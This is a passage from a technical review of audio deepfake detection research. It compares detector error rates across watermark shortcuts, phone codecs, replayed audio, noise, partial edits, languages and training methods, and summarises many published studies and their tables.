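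Real detectors depended on silence too. Removing the silence from RawNet2's training clips raised its EER on the 2019 set from 3.6% to 15.5%. For a recurrent network trained with the silence in place, trimming only the test clips raised the EER from 7.4% to 35.3%. The length of the pauses does not account for all of this, because trimming also removes the faint room and microphone noise present in the silence of a real recording. That noise is legitimate evidence, since a generator may fail to imitate it.

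Watermarking, a safety measure, has created a newer shortcut. Some companies add an inaudible signal to synthetic speech so that software can later identify it as synthetic. Chatterbox, for instance, adds a watermark called PerTh by default. Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, trained two copies of AASIST on ASVspoof 2019 LA, one on the original clips and one with PerTh added to every fake. They trimmed silence throughout, which raises the error rates but removes the older shortcut.

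| Test clips | EER, original training | EER, watermarked fakes in training |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 LA, only the fakes watermarked | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| 2019 LA, no watermarks | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| 2019 LA, only the genuine clips watermarked | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| In-the-Wild, no watermarks | 18.7% | 27.4% |

A developer who tested the second detector only on watermarked fakes would see an error rate of 0.7%. But the detector missed 80% of fakes without the watermark, compared with 37% for the copy with ordinary training, so anyone who removed the watermark could get most fakes past it. An attacker could also discredit real recordings by adding the watermark to them. The detector flagged 58% of watermarked genuine speech as fake, compared with 0.3% for the ordinary copy.

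Müller and Debus found a milder form of the problem in a commercial detector, which wrongly flagged 4 of 100 genuine English clips before they added the PerTh watermark and 13 of 100 afterwards. The vendor confirmed that its training data included much watermarked speech from Chatterbox and related systems. Removing the watermark from fakes did not help them evade detection, because the detector had also learned other signs of synthesis.

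Developers can prevent this shortcut by training on watermarked and unwatermarked copies of both classes. In the experiment, this brought the EER on In-the-Wild back to 17.4%, and the watermark then had almost no effect on the detector's decisions. But this only works for cues that developers already know about. *Harder or Different?* also trimmed silence, another known cue, and RawNet2's EER on In-the-Wild still rose by 40.6 points, so its training data must have contained other misleading cues.

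### The same fakes against nine kinds of genuine speech

Genuine recordings differ between collections as much as fakes do. In *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, Kwok, Yip and colleagues paired fakes from 164 synthesisers with nine sets of genuine speech and calculated a separate EER for every pair. All three detectors they tested use a version of wav2vec 2.0 and were trained mainly on ASVspoof 2019 LA. These are the results for the best one:

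| Genuine speech | Average EER over 164 synthesisers | EER on the hardest synthesiser |
|---|---|---|
| News sentences read in a studio (VCTK) | 1% | 31% |
| Audiobooks, clear recordings | 3% | 43% |
| Acted emotional speech | 4% | 57% |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 7% | 73% |
| Social media (In-the-Wild) | 8% | 65% |
| Audiobooks, noisy or accented | 10% | 69% |
| Interviews (two sets) | 12% | 72–75% |
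| Meetings, one distant microphone | 14% | 90% |

The fakes are the same in every row, yet the average EER ranges from 1% to 14%. A laboratory that used only studio speech would report 1%. That rate is low partly because the studio speech is familiar to the detectors, since the genuine speech in ASVspoof 2019 also comes from VCTK. *AUDETER* (2025), a large dataset of recent synthetic speech, shows the same effect. Error rates for a given TTS system changed with the collection of real speech used for comparison.

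The last column gives the worst of 164 results in each row, which matters to anyone facing an attacker who can choose the synthesiser. In most rows, the detector does worse than guessing on this measure. However, the worst case tends to look worse as researchers test more synthesisers.

### Do conditions multiply faster than data?

Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, make these results part of a broader argument. A recording is the product of a device, a room, a codec, a speaking style, a language, an accent and, if it is fake, a generator. To cover every combination with n examples each, a developer needs

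n × devices × rooms × codecs × styles × languages × accents × generators

examples, and the list could go on. Suppose there are 10 devices, 10 rooms, 10 codecs, 5 styles, 20 languages and 50 generators. Even without accents, that makes 5 million combinations, and one more generator adds 100,000. Data collection only adds examples, while each new condition multiplies the combinations. Berisha and colleagues call the growing shortfall "coverage debt". They add that some combinations are rare or private, such as bank calls, and that attackers will look for the gaps.

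When Kwok and colleagues' results for the best detector were regrouped by type of genuine speech and by the year the fakes were released, errors were low for fakes from 2019 and 2021, modest for 2022 and much higher for 2024. The rise was steepest when the genuine speech came from meetings, interviews and social media.

The trend over time does not establish that newer generators leave less evidence, because it fits equally well with a detector whose training was out of date. The "year" is when a dataset came out, and a dataset from 2024 can include older generators. Of the 164 synthesisers, 123 come from ASVspoof 2019 and 2021, which are closely related to the detector's training data, so the old fakes also resembled those it was trained on. One of the 2024 datasets, LlamaPartialSpoof, includes recordings in which only some of the speech is fake, and detecting these is a different task.

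Berisha and colleagues also cite the 2021 ASVspoof challenge, where the lowest error rate on the deepfake (DF) task fell for 42 days while teams tuned their systems on a practice set. On day 43 the organisers switched to the final set, which had new attacks and codecs, and the lowest error rate jumped above its starting point.

It is hard to dispute that coverage will always be incomplete, but this leads to high error rates only if a detector learns nothing about one combination from the others. Berisha and colleagues argue that little carries over, because detection relies on small leftover differences between real and synthetic speech, and these vary too much between conditions for a detector to reuse much of what it learns.

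Later experiments contradict the strong form of that claim. Shin and colleagues' detector was trained on VCTK voices and improved on LibriSpeech voices. Huang and colleagues measured the effect of variety directly, using ten test collections outside the training data. With the number of training clips fixed, drawing them from eight speech collections instead of one consistently lowered the error. Among the generator experiments, 16 generators with 2,500 clips each gave the best overall result. Their overall error measure fell as a power law, so each doubling of the number of sources or generators removed roughly the same fraction of the remaining error. Although their final detector had examples of only a tiny share of the possible combinations, it averaged an EER of 1.65% on eight unfamiliar collections and caught 96.0% of the fakes from the nine commercial services.

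But a power law never reaches zero, and the remaining errors are unevenly spread. The EER ranged from 0.1% to 6.5% across the eight collections. Among the commercial services, the detector missed 4.0% of fakes on average but 13.7% of those from ElevenLabs. An attacker would therefore gain by choosing the right service, though far less than against the detectors in the cross-testing experiment. On *ML-ITW* (2026), a collection of social-media speech from 180 public figures in 14 languages, better training data improved detection substantially, but results were still worse than on standard benchmarks.

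The argument about timing also holds. Regular updates help only after developers have samples of a new generator. Before then, even a broadly trained system can miss most of the generator's speech, as the 39.9% detection rate on Qwen3 shows. Berisha and colleagues' advice to judge security by the weakest condition instead of the average is therefore still sound, although that condition need not be nearly as bad as their figures suggest.

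### Must real and synthetic speech overlap?

Berisha and colleagues also argue that some errors would remain no matter how much data was available. They expect some fakes to become statistically indistinguishable from real speech as generators improve and phone lines or noise blur the sound, which would guarantee a minimum error for every detector. They acknowledge that their analysis mainly illustrates the coverage problem.

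The mathematics behind the claim is simple. If a detector may use any rule at all, the lowest possible average of its two error rates is

(1 − V) / 2,

where V, the total variation distance, is 0 if real and fake recordings have identical statistics and 1 if they do not overlap at all. With V at 0.98, the minimum is 1%. Any overlap makes the minimum greater than zero, but the argument gives no reason to expect 10% instead of one in a million.

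Current results suggest that detectors can reach a very low error rate on clean speech. Selvarajan and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 0.02% to 0.20% for the error rate of the leading detector on the Podonos test. But a detector could also score well on that test by recognising the three public collections that the genuine clips came from.

Shin and colleagues turned real speech into spectrograms and rebuilt the sound with BigVGAN, the vocoder used in their F5-TTS system. The detector, XLS-R with SLS, could barely tell the rebuilt speech from the originals, with equal error rates (EERs) of 38% on LibriSpeech and 46% on VCTK. With another vocoder, Vocos, the EERs were 12% and 22%. So the vocoder, one of the two stages of a modern generator, can leave almost no evidence that this detector uses. Some evidence did remain, since the EER on rebuilt VCTK speech fell from 46% to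 36% after the extra training on VCTK fakes, even though that training included no rebuilt real speech.

Very short recordings are the clearest examples of speech that is inherently hard to classify. In *Harder or Different?*, cutting clips to a quarter of a second raised every detector's EER by at least 8 percentage points, even when the training data matched the test data. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, error rates were lower for longer segments. The minimum error therefore depends on the amount and condition of the speech as well as on the generator.

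## What do phone lines, replay, noise and other languages do to detection?

An ordinary "narrowband" phone call carries only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz. The network samples the sound 8,000 times a second, which cannot capture anything above 4,000 hertz, and filters narrow the band further. "Wideband" calls, which 4G and 5G networks support, carry roughly 50 to 7,000 hertz. Most research recordings go up to 8,000 hertz, so a detector that screens phone calls has a narrower range of frequencies to analyze.

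### What a call removes

Other steps alter the sound that remains:

- A codec compresses the speech. Uncompressed research audio takes about 256 kilobits per second, while GSM, an early mobile-phone codec, takes 13. It discards detail that listeners barely miss.
- Internet calls send speech in short packets. If some go missing, the receiving software fills the gap, for example by repeating the preceding sound.
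- Noise suppression removes steady background sound, and sometimes faint parts of the speech with it.

Detectors often depend on these details. Staněk and colleagues examined three detectors. One responded mainly to silence and background sound, and another to speech sounds such as "s", whose energy lies largely above the telephone band.

*SONAR* (2025), which presents a detector with the same name as the SONAR test set, measured the effect of bandwidth alone. As the sampling rate of the test clips fell from 16,000 to 4,000 samples per second, the EER rose steadily from about 6% to about 50%. The lowest rate leaves only frequencies below 2,000 hertz, a narrower band than a phone call carries. Fine-tuning on clips with matching bandwidth restored most of the accuracy.

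Some evidence that speech is synthetic survives phone compression, but it may be weak. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) trained a simple classifier on 36 measurements of clean speech, such as pitch and resonance. Its equal error rate (EER) rose from 9.5% on clean speech to 23.5% on speech that had been through phone codecs. The EER of a version that used only four measurements of the vocal tract's lowest resonance rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%, mainly because that version was already less accurate on clean speech.

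### Error rates by codec

ASVspoof 2021 LA allows a direct comparison of codecs because its organisers balanced speakers and attacks across seven conditions. For the public telephone network condition, they placed calls from a mobile phone in Spain and could not control which codecs the network used.

The table gives EERs for Tak and colleagues' detector, both the basic version and the one with an attention layer and RawBoost. The last column is for E2E-SD, a system for locating fake passages, from *Clustering-Free End-to-End Spoof Diarization with Encoder-Decoder Attractors* (2026). E2E-SD was trained without codecs or added distortions.

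| Condition | Samples per second | Kilobits per second | XLS-R, basic | XLS-R with attention layer and RawBoost | E2E-SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No codec | 16,000 | 250 | 2.1% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| G.722 | 16,000 | 64 | 2.8% | 0.7% | 5.7% |
| Opus | 16,000 | about 16 | 4.6% | 1.0% | 26.2% |
| A-law | 8,000 | 64 | 3.3% | 0.6% | 14.6% |
| μ-law | 8,000 | 64 | 3.2% | 0.5% | 15.0% |
| GSM | 8,000 | 13 | 7.6% | 0.8% | 41.9% |
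| Public telephone network | 8,000 | unknown | 19.1% | 0.6% | 32.5% |

On the same GSM recordings, the best version of the XLS-R detector has an EER of 0.8%, while E2E-SD has 41.9%. Adding an attention layer to the basic XLS-R detector cut its EER from 7.6% to 5.0%, and adding RawBoost as well cut it to 0.8%. These additions explain only part of the gap, since the basic version already did far better than E2E-SD. E2E-SD's results also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points on GSM.

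The harm a codec does depends on its bit rate as well as its bandwidth. A-law halves the sampling rate but encodes the remaining sound fairly precisely, and it did less harm to both XLS-R and E2E-SD than Opus, which keeps the wider band at a much lower bit rate. Across the ten best challenge entries, Liu and colleagues found narrowband conditions harder than wideband ones, with GSM and the public telephone network the worst. Distance made little difference. Internet calls from France to Singapore were about as hard as calls within a local network.

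ASVspoof 5 has 11 codec conditions, four of them narrowband. *Exploring WavLM Back-ends for Speech Spoofing and Deepfake Detection* (Stourbe, Miara and colleagues, 2024) reports results by codec for an entry that combined three detectors built on WavLM. The EER was 0.9% on uncompressed speech, 1.1–3.0% with conventional wideband codecs and 3.2–6.5% in the narrowband conditions. The team trained the detectors with noise, echo and media formats, but not with telephone codecs.

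Detection is much worse than these averages for some combinations of generator and codec. On fakes from one generator, YourTTS, the EER rose from 3.0% without compression to 25.3% with narrowband Speex, an internet-telephone codec. An attacker who finds a generator that a detector handles only moderately well may therefore evade detection much more often by calling over a poor line.

More recent detectors lose less accuracy, so telephone coding does not have to mean a high error rate, at least on this test set. The detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had EERs of 2.9–3.5% in ten of the eleven codec conditions and 4.5% in the other. Its EERs varied more by generator, from 0.5% to 7.7%. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, the vendor's own evaluation, gives EERs of 0.10–0.29% for three narrowband codecs.

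It is less clear how well commercial products handle phone audio. Podonos has made narrowband and wideband telephone versions of its test clips, using nine combinations of codec and bit rate, but according to Selvarajan and colleagues, it had published no results for them by its release of 29 October 2026. *RTCFake* (2026), which tests speech sent through real-time call software, reports that detection is still weak under extreme unfamiliar noise and on platforms that distort the sound heavily.

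### Timing on real calls

Speech timing is one cue that a codec barely affects. In *FEND*, Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva (2026) studied 1,000 calls placed by their company's automated phone agent. People answered 481, and AI assistants answered 69 on someone's behalf.

Four of five acoustic measurements differed so much between two collections of human speech that a difference between people and machines would have meant little. The fifth had an AUC of only 0.624. A classifier that used speaking rate and the gaps between words had an AUC of 0.952, and it detected 77% of the assistants with its false-positive rate limited to 5%. The assistants ran their words together, without the pauses people make to think and breathe.

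Only 62 of the 481 people in the test said enough in their first turn for the measurement, and the assistants seem to have come from a single product. The assistants also weren't imitating particular people. Voice conversion starts from a human speaker and can preserve that speaker's pauses, so timing would probably be a poor defence against it.

### Neural codecs

Neural codecs cause a different problem: a detector that treats their traces as evidence of synthesis may flag a genuine call that used one.

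*How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) gives an example of this trade-off. A detector combining XLS-R and AASIST had an EER of 33.1% on speech from codec-based generators. A version trained only on a new collection of codec-based speech lowered this to 10.7%, but its EER on ASVspoof 5 was 51.6%, compared with 9.1% for the original. The new version had learned the traces of particular codecs, which makes it more likely to misclassify speech that was only transmitted through them.

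*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) applied seven neural codecs to three benchmarks and found that accuracy fell sharply even in otherwise robust detectors, and most in those trained on codec-processed speech labelled as fake. The type of error varied by codec in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026). Low-bitrate versions of DAC and EnCodec mainly made genuine speech harder to recognise, while X-Codec had more effect on the recognition of fakes.

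### Fakes played through a loudspeaker

A caller can also play a cloned voice from one device into the microphone of another, which adds the effects of replay to the generator's traces.

Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, built the ReplayDF dataset to measure how replay affects detection. They played genuine speech and fakes from four TTS systems, in six languages, and re-recorded them with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone, producing 132.5 hours of audio. All six open detectors they tested did worse on the replayed clips. When trained on the most suitable of five datasets, the best design, wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, had an EER of 4.7% on the originals and 18.2% on the replays.

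The team then retrained it with room impulse responses, which record how a given set-up changes a sound. This cut the EER on replayed clips to about 11%. The table shows the share of clips the detector classified correctly at a fixed threshold:

| Source | Original | Replayed | Replayed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | 82.6% | 40.7% | 56.9% |
| VITS | 82.2% | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| XTTS v1.1 | 100.0% | 66.3% | 76.2% |
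| XTTS v2 | 100.0% | 59.4% | 73.6% |
| Genuine speech | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.6% |

Nearly all the new errors are missed fakes, so an operator who watched only for complaints from genuine callers would miss them. Other training data can reverse the effect. Detectors trained on collections in which fakes are noisier than genuine speech tended to flag every replayed clip, genuine or fake.

Retraining used impulse responses from the same set-ups as the test, so 11% may be optimistic for unfamiliar equipment. *ReplayFactor* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) supports this concern. He, Zhou and colleagues recorded 185,000 replayed Chinese fakes from 22 TTS systems, using nine loudspeakers and ten recording devices. Their detector, trained on replayed speech, caught 97.0% of replayed fakes from unfamiliar generators, 83.0% of those from unfamiliar devices and 73.8% when both were unfamiliar. A published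 detector without such training caught 55.4% of the replayed fakes overall. These figures cover only fakes, so they do not show how often either detector flags genuine speech.

On EchoFake, an English collection, He and colleagues cut the EER under unfamiliar conditions from 11.9% to 3.1%. The detector had an easier task here because replayed human speech also counted as an attack, so any trace of a loudspeaker was useful evidence. That definition suits a bank's login system, where nobody should be playing a recording, but not a journalist checking a clip recorded from a television.

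Equipment quality also affects the two tasks differently. In the replay part of the 2021 challenge, Liu and colleagues found that better microphones and loudspeakers made attacks harder to detect because they left fewer traces of replay. In ReplayDF, where the detector had to find traces of synthesis, poor recordings were harder because they hid more of those traces.

### Noise, enhancement and short clips

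Müller and colleagues tested whether noise alone could explain the effect of replay. They added steady noise 15 to 40 decibels below the speech, and detection rates changed by no more than about three points. The echo and coloration added by the room and equipment therefore seem to matter more than noise.

Louder or more speech-like noise harms detection more. In *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences*, Gris, Casanova and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 2,000 genuine clips from 40 members of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies and on fakes of the same people made by ten generators. When they added background voices 10 decibels quieter than the speaker, DF-Arena-1B, a one-billion-parameter detector, missed 22.2% of the fakes it had previously caught.

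*Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing* (2026) compared published detectors on Russian speech. On speech with a codec but no added noise, the best detector for each codec had an EER between 13.3% and 23.7%. The lowest EER was 29.2% with added noise and no codec, but 21.7% with both noise and Speex coding. Arena-1B had the lowest EER on AMR, a mobile-phone codec, at 13.3%, but its EER in noise was 44.6%, so testing it only on clean phone calls would mislead a buyer.

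Cleaning up noisy speech can also cause errors. DF-Arena-1B wrongly flagged 42.0% of the untouched Brazilian recordings as fake, and 98.9% after processing with Resemble Enhance, a speech-enhancement tool. Its false-positive rate was 94.8% after conversion to OGG but 18.7% after conversion to MP3. The MP3 rate is lower than the rate for untouched speech, but the comparison is loose because the compressed set also included enhanced recordings. MP3 did more harm than OGG to E2E-SD on ASVspoof 2021 DF, where low-quality MP3 raised its EER from 12.2% to 26.9% and low-quality OGG raised it only to 14.4%.

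Some products refuse very short clips. On the Podonos test, three commercial systems rejected 2.3% to 17.2% of the files. When Podonos rescored the other systems on only the files these three accepted, their accuracy changed by −1.2 to +4.2 points, so leaving out difficult files can improve a published score. A bank would still need a rule for callers who say only a word or two.

### Edited and deliberately altered speech

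A forger may need to change only a few words. Gris and colleagues cite a study in which 14.5% of real fraud cases involved partly edited audio. For their test, they regenerated a quarter, half or three-quarters of the words in each genuine clip without changing the text. In a fourth version, a language model chose a small edit that changed the meaning, such as turning "approved" into "rejected".

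DF-Arena-1B examines only the first four seconds of a clip, so it can miss an edit simply because the edit comes later. The team therefore also ran it on overlapping four-second windows across the whole clip and kept the most suspicious score. The table gives the share of edited clips it flagged:

| Edit | First four seconds | Whole clip, in windows |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of words | 26.4% | 76.2% |
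| 50% of words | 44.3% | 98.0% |
| 75% of words | 71.8% | 99.8% |
| Small change of meaning | 9.5% | 16.0% |

Scanning the whole clip helped with long edits but barely helped with the short ones that changed the meaning. Taking the highest of many scores also makes false alarms on genuine recordings more likely, and the study doesn't report how often they occurred.

The low rates are also puzzling because the detector flagged 42.0% of the original recordings and should have flagged almost unchanged clips about as often. Either the editing shifted the scores towards "genuine" or the two experiments differed in some other way, so the exact percentages should be read with caution.

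Attackers can also deliberately alter a fake to fool a detector or a speaker-verification system, and ASVspoof 5 includes both kinds of alteration. Those aimed at speaker verification may also make detection harder. On four attacks that include them, Martín-Doñas and colleagues' entry had an EER of about 5%, worse than on most other attacks, while Stourbe and colleagues' entry had EERs from 1.8% to 4.1%. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* gives detection rates of at least 99.9% for both kinds. An attacker who can repeatedly test fakes against the detector itself might evade it more often.

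### Languages, accents and speaker groups

All three detectors that Gris and colleagues tested did poorly on the unedited and edited Brazilian fakes together. AASIST had an EER of 49.6% and its smaller version 53.9%, and both flagged at least 90% of the genuine speech as fake. DF-Arena-1B, which was trained on multilingual data, had an EER of 33.8%.

Language is only one possible reason. The recordings come from a parliament, with echo and varied microphones, and many of the generators are recent. DF-Arena-1B's EER ranged from 6.3% on OpenVoice-v2 to 44.8% on Qwen3-TTS, even though the language and the genuine speech were the same for every generator. Parliamentary acoustics cannot be the whole explanation either, because detectors trained on English had EERs of 30.7% to 63.0% on an earlier Portuguese collection of clean audiobook recordings. An experiment by Moreno and colleagues, summarised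 by Gris and colleagues, gives better evidence that language has an effect. It used the same TTS design in every language, and detection rates still differed systematically between languages.

Within Brazil, DF-Arena-1B's EER differed by 2.9 points between men and women and by 2.3 points between the best and worst of five regions. Gris and colleagues conclude that the method of forgery matters far more than who is speaking, because detection rates differed by 51.8 points between generators. However, EER and detection rate are different measures, and each region has only eight speakers. Each group's EER is also calculated at its own threshold, so a real system could reject genuine callers from two groups at different rates even if the groups' EERs were similar.

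According to Gris and colleagues, the FairSSD audit ran six detectors on 0.9 million recordings and found most of the detectors biased by gender, age and accent, with higher false-positive rates for men. They also cite work by Fursule and colleagues, in which separate thresholds for men and women cut the gap in false-positive rates by 54–75% without reducing overall accuracy. To use separate thresholds on live calls, an operator would have to know or guess each caller's gender before judging whether the voice is real.

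## Can better training close the gap?

A detector that fails on Portuguese speech, phone codecs or a new generator may have had no examples of them in its training data. Developers can add such examples, change the pretraining, redesign the network or retrain as new generators appear. Researchers have tried all of these, and the gains range from large to negligible.

### Post-training on 74,000 hours

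Ge and colleagues added examples on a very large scale. They started from seven ordinary pretrained models, with 95 million to 2.2 billion parameters, and post-trained them to separate genuine speech from speech with artefacts. The resulting models are called AntiDeepfake. The training set has 56,000 hours of genuine speech, nearly 90% of it from one audiobook collection, Multilingual LibriSpeech. It also has 18,000 hours of artificial speech, of four kinds:

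- 8,800 hours of vocoded speech, made by reducing real recordings to acoustic features and turning these back into sound
- 6,200 hours of TTS and voice conversion
- 1,800 hours of restored speech, in which a neural network has cleaned up real recordings
- 1,500 hours of real speech that has passed through neural codecs

Only about a third of the artificial speech is therefore fake in the ordinary sense. Vocoded copies are useful because each one keeps the words, speaker and timing of its original, so a network can only tell the two apart by the traces the vocoder leaves. Developers can also make them quickly from any recording, without building a TTS system.

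But vocoding reproduces only the last stage of a generator. Shin and colleagues kept the vocoder fixed and found that the larger change in detectability came from the earlier stage, which generates the spectrogram. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) argues that relying on vocoder-based training systems biases a detector towards a narrow set of cues. The codec recordings may also add false alarms on calls that use neural codecs, because the training labels mark those recordings as fake.

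The next table gives EERs for the post-trained models without fine-tuning. All these models were trained with RawBoost distortions, and none of the test collections was in the training data. ADD 2023 is in Mandarin, and FakeOrReal is an older English collection. MMS is a version of wav2vec 2.0 pretrained on more than 1,000 languages.

| Model | Parameters | ADD 2023 | FakeOrReal | In-the-Wild | Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
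|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Small | 95 million | 13.0% | 17.9% | 4.2% | 33.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 317 million | 13.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 33.4% |
| MMS-300M | 317 million | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 32.8% |
| HuBERT-XL | 964 million | 18.9% | 3.2% | 5.2% | 34.1% |
| MMS-1B | 965 million | 9.1% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 27.7% |
| XLS-R-1B | 965 million | 5.4% | 12.1% | 1.4% | 26.8% |
| XLS-R-2B | 2.2 billion | 4.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 27.8% |

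The lowest EER of any version on Deepfake-Eval-2024 was 25.78%, from XLS-R-2B trained without RawBoost. Larger models generally did better. The two MMS models offer a fairly clean comparison of size, and the larger one did better on three of the four collections. HuBERT-XL was an exception, but Ge and colleagues trained it at 50 times the learning rate of the others, so its poor results may not be due to its design.

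These figures do not show how much the 74,000 hours contributed, because the team did not post-train the same models on less data. A second experiment isolates post-training as a whole. Ge and colleagues fine-tuned five models on the training part of Deepfake-Eval-2024, with and without the post-training stage, and tested them on segments of different lengths:

| Model | 4 seconds, no post-training | 4 seconds, post-trained | 50 seconds, no post-training | 50 seconds, post-trained |
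|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 24.4% | 19.6% | 21.5% | 11.4% |
| MMS-300M | 19.8% | 17.2% | 12.3% | 10.8% |
| MMS-1B | 19.9% | 12.1% | 11.5% | 9.4% |
| XLS-R-1B | 20.0% | 11.9% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| XLS-R-2B | 12.9% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 9.7% |

Post-training cut the error of XLS-R-1B on four-second segments by eight points but made almost no difference to XLS-R-2B. It did not improve either MMS model on ten-second segments. All runs used the same random seed, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance. Longer segments usually lowered the error, with or without post-training.

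Training on data from the target source also accounts for much of the improvement. After fine-tuning on the same collection, even the original AASIST, which has no pretraining, had an EER of 17.0% on four-second segments, slightly better than the post-trained MMS-300M and clearly better than wav2vec 2.0 Large. An operator without labelled examples from the target source would get an EER closer to the 26% measured without fine-tuning.

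### Changing the pretraining itself

In *Alethia*, Zhu, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) looked for the problem earlier, in the pretraining task. They work for Reality Defender, which sells a detector.

Zhu and colleagues first kept the usual pretraining tasks but trained wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on 1,000 hours of real and fake speech, both from scratch and starting from the published models. After fine-tuning, the average EER over 50 test sets changed by between −0.3 and +1.2 points compared with the originals. They attribute this to the discrete codes and labels that the models learn to predict. On a measure of shared information, 100 HuBERT-style labels scored 0.563 for the identity of speech sounds but only 0.064 for whether the speech was fake, so learning to predict such labels does little to preserve traces of synthesis.

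Alethia replaces the labels with two objectives that keep more detail:

1. A frozen "teacher", either WavLM Large or XLS-R-1B, processes the whole clip. The new model receives the clip with parts masked, averages the outputs of all its layers into one sequence of vectors, and uses this sequence to predict the teacher's vectors at six different layers.
2. A decoder uses the same averaged sequence to rebuild the spectrogram of the unmasked clip from random noise. This method is called flow matching.

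For flow matching, the training program mixes the real spectrogram with noise. Leaving out a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable, the mixture is

x = t × spectrogram + (1 − t) × noise,

where t lies between 0 and 1. The decoder has to predict the difference, spectrogram − noise, which is the direction from the noise to the real sound. The total loss is the mismatch with the teacher plus 0.25 times the error in this direction. Neither objective uses labels that mark clips as real or fake.

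Zhu and colleagues started with 30,000 hours of pretraining data. They made 18,000 of those hours by running volunteers' recordings from Common Voice through text-to-speech and voice-conversion tools. They then removed clips with too little speech, several speakers or poor quality, which left 19,000 hours split about evenly between real and fake speech.

They then fine-tuned Alethia and several general models on the same 12,000 hours, with the same simple back end. Over 50 test sets, the one-billion-parameter Alethia had an average EER of 5.2%, compared with 6.0% for XLS-R-1B, its teacher. On the harder test sets, the figures were 11.5% and 13.2%. Alethia's accuracy was below 90% on 11 test sets, compared with 17 for XLS-R-1B. The gain was larger on singing, which was not in the fine-tuning data, with an EER of 10.8% compared with 13.2%.

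The fine-tuning was identical, so the difference comes from pretraining, but it could reflect the new objectives, the extra 19,000 hours or both. In a further test, removing only flow matching raised the smaller Alethia's average EER by 0.5 points, but raised its EER on fakes from diffusion and flow-matching generators by 5.6 points. Its EER on all other fakes fell by 0.1 points. Flow matching therefore helps mainly with generators that work similarly to the decoder.

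### Splitting a model into experts

A transformer layer includes a feed-forward network, which processes each time step separately. *From Self-Supervised Speech Models to Mixture-of-Experts for Robust Anti-Spoofing* (Daumain, Matrouf and colleagues, 2026) replaces this network with four copies, called experts, in six layers of WavLM Large. In each of these layers, a small gating network summarises the clip and sends it to one expert. All four experts start with the pretrained weights and can specialise during training. The model grows from 178 million to 329 million parameters, but only one expert per layer runs on each clip.

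The change cut the average EER over Speech DF Arena's 14 test sets from 5.46% to 4.81%. About nine-tenths of the gain came from the four Chinese ADD sets, and the training data included part of ADD 2022. The EER stayed at 1.5% on In-the-Wild and rose from 2.4% to 3.1% on ASVspoof 2021 LA.

Daumain and colleagues tried 15 configurations, with averages from 4.81% to 5.77%, and chose the best by its results on the test sets, so part of the improvement may be luck. They also found no clear sign that the experts had specialised, since clips from different generators took similar routes through the model.

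Ordinary training choices seem to matter more than using a mixture of experts. WavLM Large trained with the method of *Teffic-Audio* had a pooled EER of 4.3%. On the same 14 sets, Daumain and colleagues' baseline had 15.0%, and their best mixture of experts had 12.3%. The back ends also differ, but the gap is far larger than any gain from the mixture of experts.

### When another dataset does harm

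Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of SSL-Based Feature Extractors and Back-End Classifiers for Spoofing Detection*, fine-tuned XLS-R with a deep convolutional back end, first on ASVspoof 5 alone and then with other collections added. One of these was MLAAD, a growing collection of TTS fakes in many languages. They tested on versions of the ASVspoof 2021 sets without the silent parts. These are the EERs:

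| Test set | ASVspoof 5 only | With MLAAD | With MLAAD, ASVspoof 2019 and VCTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| FakeOrReal | 4.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| ASVspoof 2021 LA | 11.3% | 8.2% | 5.2% |
| ASVspoof 2021 DF | 8.2% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 4.7% | 12.4% | 11.5% |

Dao and colleagues conclude that simply adding data degrades performance, but performance fell on only one test set, the one closest to the original training data, and improved on the others. The team used one of those others, In-the-Wild, to choose the best version of each model, so that result doesn't test the models on unfamiliar speech.

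The harm on ASVspoof 5 was also confined to compressed audio. The EER fell from 0.95% to 0.53% on uncompressed clips, but exceeded 27% in two of the eleven codec conditions. A map of the detector's internal features suggests a possible reason. Clips clustered by dataset as well as by class, and adding MLAAD drew genuine ASVspoof 5 clips towards the fakes. Because MLAAD contains only fakes, a network can label its clips correctly just by recognising the collection, and may then misclassify genuine clips that sound similar. This evidence is only suggestive, because the map reduces many dimensions to two and does not show which features the detector used.

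Training on clips compressed with codecs might have prevented the problem. Dao and colleagues distorted their training clips with echo, noise, music and other voices, but not with compression. A wider mix of distortions that included codecs sharply cut Teffic-Audio's error on ASVspoof 5, but its developers did not test the effect of codecs alone.

MLAAD also helped more with Spanish than with Chinese. It includes about eight hours of fake Spanish but no Chinese. Adding it cut the detector's EER on a Spanish collection from 17.9% to 3.0%, but on a Chinese one only from 27.2% to 23.5%. With two of the other three back ends, the Chinese results got slightly worse. This suggests that even a little speech in the target language helps a lot. However, MLAAD also includes fakes in 22 other languages, the Chinese test was noisy, and the team did not try MLAAD without its Spanish part.

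### Retraining on new generators

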